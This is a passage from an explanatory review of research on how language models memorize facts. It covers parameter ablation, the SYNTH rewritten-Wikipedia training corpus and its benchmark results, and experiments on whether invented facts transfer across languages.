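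The study includes a causal experiment that set a tiny fraction of Pythia-1B's parameters to zero. The model then recited almost none of the memorized passages, while its loss on other passages changed little. This shows that recitation depends on those parameters, but it does not test what controls the timing.

The tracing study contains a weak hint of a plateau for facts. After 20 billion to 41 billion tokens, OLMo's accuracy was only weakly correlated with how often each fact appeared, although accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean had already stopped rising quickly. By 125 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.95. A model would produce the early pattern if it gave common answers to each type of question and ignored the subject, as the biography models do during their plateau. But low accuracy in many languages could also have weakened the correlation.

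A proper test would compare the model's loss on real answers with the no-knowledge baseline. That baseline is much harder to calculate for real people than for invented ones, because a real name can be a clue to a birthplace or occupation. The result would also be harder to interpret because some people are mentioned more often than others, so the model might reach the end of the plateau for famous people long before it learned anything about obscure ones.

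### Rewriting Wikipedia

If varied descriptions help a model store facts in a usable form, developers could rewrite their sources instead of collecting more text. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes an extreme version of this, a training corpus called SYNTH that contains almost 80 billion tokens of model-written text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

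For the part of SYNTH intended for memorization, one language model writes about 100 queries for each segment of an article. The queries vary in type, difficulty and the kind of person who might be asking. A second model uses the segment and a related passage to write an answer and a chain of reasoning for each query. Other parts of SYNTH cover tasks such as arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

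The main comparison uses three 600-million-parameter models with the same architecture and number of training steps. One was trained on SYNTH, one on ordinary English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The Wikipedia and PDF models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers trained them further on conversations and exam-style questions.

| Pretraining text | Approximate passes | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
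|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 17 | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 1.2 | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 2 | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The comparison shows that the choice of training data makes a large difference. Longer training can't explain it, since all three models trained for the same number of steps. But the comparison doesn't show that variety is responsible, because SYNTH differs from plain Wikipedia in at least two other ways.

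The first is how often each fact appeared in training. The Wikipedia model trained on the whole encyclopedia about 17 times. The SYNTH model trained on its corpus about twice, with roughly 100 queries per segment, so it saw about 200 texts based on each segment. Each text covers only some of the facts, but a fact from the chosen articles probably appeared much more often than it did in training on plain Wikipedia. Concentrating on fewer subjects can raise accuracy by itself, as it did when researchers reduced the number of people in a biography corpus mixed with web text.

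The second is format, since SYNTH consists largely of questions or instructions with their answers. It therefore resembles the tests and gives the model practice at answering while it learns the facts. In bioS, mixed training made most facts extractable without any variation in the biographies. The two comparison models saw exam-style questions only after pretraining, an order that worked less well in most of the experiments. Their multiple-choice scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the models may also have failed to use what they had learned.

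The reasoning that accompanies the answers does not explain the gain in factual knowledge. When the researchers removed it and retrained the model, the average score on five tests of factual recall fell only from 13.6% to 13.1%. Scores fell much more on a test of truthfulness and a test of nuclear science.

A fair test of variety would present each fact equally often in every version of the corpus. One version would repeat the original articles, another would paraphrase them as prose, and a third would turn them into questions and answers. *It's All Training* also describes adapting a model to telecommunications with rewritten technical standards and Wikipedia articles. The model's score on a specialist test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%, but it was not compared with a model trained on the original documents.

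SYNTH seems to reduce one problem from the biography experiments, confident answers about people missing from the training data. The right response to about a fifth of its memorization queries is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. The researchers asked their largest model about 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles not used to make SYNTH. It declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of the subjects it had trained on. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable statements were correct, compared with 82% for the trained subjects. The researchers did not train a version without the queries that call for refusal, correction or doubt, so it is unclear how much those queries contribute to the model's refusals.

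### Varied facts that stay in one language

Stating a fact in varied ways in one language does little to help a model use it in another. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on web text in two languages and added 2,048 invented facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents per language, in forms such as advertisements, news items and forum replies.

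In models trained on one language, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from about a third with no exposures to 96% with around 1,000, although the questions never appeared in training. This adds to the evidence from biographies mixed with web text, where most tests had the model complete a sentence in a familiar form. The questions are still easy to connect with the documents. One reads "Arqous is a seasoning extracted from" and offers four kinds of stalk as answers. The experiment had no comparison group of facts repeated in a single wording, so it does not measure how much varied wording helped.

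The models may have learned so well because the documents appeared so often. A fact with 1,000 exposures came up about once every 7 million tokens in the smaller bilingual models, which trained on 7.2 billion tokens, whereas each person came up once every 320 million tokens in the mixing experiments where a small model learned almost nothing.

To measure transfer between languages, Gaber and colleagues divided the facts into 16 groups. Each group had a different combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. They then fitted a line to the results:

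> accuracy in language A = constant + b × exposures in A + c × exposures in B

The ratio c/b measures how much one exposure in the other language helps, relative to one in the question's language. If it is 100%, learning a fact in Arabic helps as much with an English question as learning it in English. The table gives the average for both directions.

| Training languages | Parameters | Value of an exposure in the other language |
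|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| The same, with half of each token's vector shared | 360 million | 82.7% |
| English and Arabic written with English words | 360 million | 12.6% |
| English and Russian written with English words | 360 million | 23.3% |

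The small negative value is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers set the exposures themselves, so the evidence is causal. A shortage of varied documents probably did not cause the failure, since five shuffled biographies per person were enough in bioS.

As in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, giving the two copies of English separate tokens was enough to prevent transfer, although the copies were otherwise identical. Giving matching tokens the same vectors at the start of training raised the value to 78.6%, compared with 99% when the researchers kept the vectors almost completely tied. Training therefore makes the vectors of some matching tokens diverge even when they start out identical.

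For Arabic and Russian, the researchers replaced each word with an English equivalent but kept the original word order and grammar. This substitution helped, but most of the value of a foreign exposure was still missing. When they shuffled the Arabic dictionary so that the English words no longer matched the Arabic meanings, the value fell from 12.6% to 3.0%. Shared tokens therefore help mainly when they also share a meaning.

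These results fit the evidence that models retrieve facts through names. "Arqous" has different tokens in English and Arabic, so a model that has learned to retrieve "celery" from the English name may not retrieve it from the Arabic one. Varying the English documents strengthens the link from the English name but does not teach the model the link from the Arabic name.

They also cast doubt on part of the multilingual tracing study. Liu and colleagues found hundreds of facts that OLMo recalled in other languages even though the facts were rare in those languages, and attributed most of these to transfer from English. This is plausible for languages that use the Latin alphabet, because a name like "Paris" can be the same in several of them. But many of the Arabic facts concerned continents and religions, which have few possible answers, so the model may have guessed some of them. Researchers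 studying an existing corpus cannot distinguish a correct guess from a fact that the model learned in English.
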